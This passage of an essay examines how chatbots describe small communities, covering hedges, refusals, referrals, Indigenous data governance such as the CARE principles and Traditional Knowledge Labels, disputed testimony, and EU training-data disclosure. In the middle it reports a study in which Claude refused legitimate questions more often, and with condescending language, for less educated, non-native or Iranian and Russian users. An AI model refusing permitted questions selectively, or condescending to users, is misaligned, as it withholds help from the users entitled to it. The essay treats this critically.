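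But warnings that appear only on answers about small communities could make those communities seem strange. If a chatbot writes that "the French bury their dead within a week or two" but that a small people's customs "vary and are poorly understood", readers may think of the French as normal and the other people as mysterious, even though French families differ too. Developers could reduce this problem by having chatbots mention variation within any group, large or small, when there is evidence of it.

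The wording should also make clear that the gap is in writing about the community. "Few members of this community have published accounts of its funerals" describes the evidence, while "its funerals are little known" suggests something odd about the funerals, which the community knows well. Amazônia IA made a similar mistake in Silva's study when it presented a gap in its own information as a lack of recognized Indigenous artists.

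Abstention can keep readers from learning about small groups. Suppose a chatbot declines to describe any community on which it finds fewer than ten independent sources. It would describe France but not the invented community, and a teacher planning a lesson on mourning might then leave that community out. The chatbot could instead decline only to say how many days mourning lasts, and still tell the reader that families hold a period of mourning, that visitors have described only a few of them, and that a guest should ask.

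Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), MIT researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on questions about science and common misconceptions, adding short invented biographies of the users. Claude refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography, according to MIT News' *Study*. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language 43.7% of the time for less educated users and less than 1% of the time for highly educated ones.

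Claude also refused to answer some questions on anatomy, nuclear power and history for less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

The models in this study are several generations old, the questions weren't about communities, and the researchers didn't measure effects on actual users. But the results suggest that abstention may harm some users more than others. A young man from the invented community who asks in his second language how to mourn his father might get a refusal, while an anthropology student gets a full answer to the same question. Developers should therefore test whether refusals depend on who is asking as well as on which group the question is about.

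Referrals create work for the people who receive them. If 3,000 people a month ask about the community and one in ten follows a referral to the village association, its volunteers will get about ten messages a day from strangers. The association should have a chance to decline referrals, or to write one page that answers the usual questions.

### Community authority over descriptions

So far, the developers have made all the decisions about what to tell readers. Several Indigenous organizations argue that the communities should have this authority. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Authority to control includes a people's right to decide how data represent and identify them. The principles respond to an open data movement that had concentrated on making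 data easy to find and reuse. They are not laws, so developers don't have to follow them.

Traditional Knowledge Labels apply similar ideas to individual recordings, photographs and texts. Communities adapt these labels with help from an organization called Local Contexts, and archives display them next to the material. A community can use a label to ask people to give it credit, avoid commercial use, or listen to a song only in a certain season. Another label is for material the community hasn't verified, and it would suit the five visitors' pages.

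Labels work better with retrieval than with training. A chatbot that retrieves a labeled page can show the label with its answer and check later whether the community has changed it. When a model is trained on a labeled song, the label becomes a few more tokens that may have no lasting connection to the song. The model also can't easily restrict what it has learned to one season. Even with retrieval, a label is only a request, so it protects nothing if the developer ignores it.

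Australia has detailed protocols for Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, which includes stories, songs, languages and ceremonies. In its protocols, Creative Australia, the national arts agency, asks artists and writers to consult the right people, get their consent, respect secrecy, give credit and share benefits. In *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World*, an article for the Australian Society of Authors, Gul (2026) calls considering such protocols an important part of the writing process. These protocols suit a novelist who can spend months talking to one community. A chatbot writes its description in seconds, so its developers would have to consult thousands of communities in advance.

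Communities can also build their own systems. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of themselves reading sentences in te reo Māori, the Māori language, in ten days at the request of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. Te Hiku used the recordings to develop speech recognition. Its license is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and allows uses that benefit Māori, so it didn't release the recordings for unrestricted use.

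This shows that a community can use AI without giving up control of its data. However, te reo Māori has around 200,000 speakers, as well as its own broadcasters and schools. A people of 20,000 may have no engineers and no money to hire any. A short statement might be more realistic for them, such as "Our families mourn in different ways, so please ask." Chatbots could fetch and quote it whenever someone asks about mourning.

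A community's authority over descriptions of itself also needs limits. If leaders could veto everything that others write, they could suppress reports of corruption or violence, including reports by their own members. A community has a much stronger claim to control descriptions of a secret ceremony than to control news reports that its treasurer stole community money.

### When members disagree or decline

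It can also be hard to tell who speaks for a community. In the 1990s, a group of Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island because it would violate sacred traditions that only women were allowed to know. Other Ngarrindjeri women had never heard of these traditions and disputed them. The women who opposed the bridge mostly refused to testify before a royal commission, which concluded in 1995 that the traditions were invented. The evidence against them included a major study of the Ngarrindjeri by the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt, who had recorded no such traditions. In 2001, a federal judge who heard further evidence was not satisfied that the traditions were invented.

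The Berndts didn't mention secret women's traditions among the Ngarrindjeri, and this counted against the women who described them, although a published study might miss a tradition that women keep secret. A chatbot that had read the study could easily have written that there were no such traditions. It would have done better to write that some women described them, others disputed them, and the published record wasn't enough to settle the question.

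Attributing claims in this way lets a chatbot describe a dispute without taking a side. Suppose the elders of the invented community ask AI companies to state that everyone mourns for seven days. The companies could say that the elders teach this and that some families mourn for a year. The elders might object that only they have the right to speak about mourning. But if the companies accepted the elders' version, the description would leave out the families who mourn for a year.

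Attribution can also mislead readers. If two cousins disagree with the rest of their village, attributing each view can make the village look evenly split. A chatbot should indicate how many people hold each view, though it often can't find this out for a small community.

Some communities would rather not be described at all. Audra Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist who studied her own community of Kahnawà:ke, has written about leaving out some of what she learned there, so a gap in her work may be deliberate. If a community has published such a wish, a chatbot could respect it and explain the omission, for example by writing "This community asks outsiders not to share details of its funerals." Without the explanation, readers can't tell the refusal from ignorance and may turn to a travel blog instead.

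A community that stays offline to protect its privacy may never publish such a request. Developers would have to ask, and even asking may be unwelcome.

### What the EU requires developers to disclose

A reader or a community might at least want to know what a model was trained on. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, companies list the types of content, name the large public datasets, and describe the languages in general terms. They also list the web domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10% of those their crawlers collected from.

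The summaries disclose very little about coverage. Companies report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to give each language's share, the number of pages about any particular community, or who wrote those pages. The law's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and a list of large domains is more useful for that.

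A village association's website would almost certainly be too small to make the list. A big travel site might be on it, but the summary wouldn't show whether the site mentions the invented community or whether a member wrote the page. The summary also doesn't cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question. A company could therefore follow the template fully without disclosing that its model's account of the community's mourning came from five visitors, the last of whom left in 1998.
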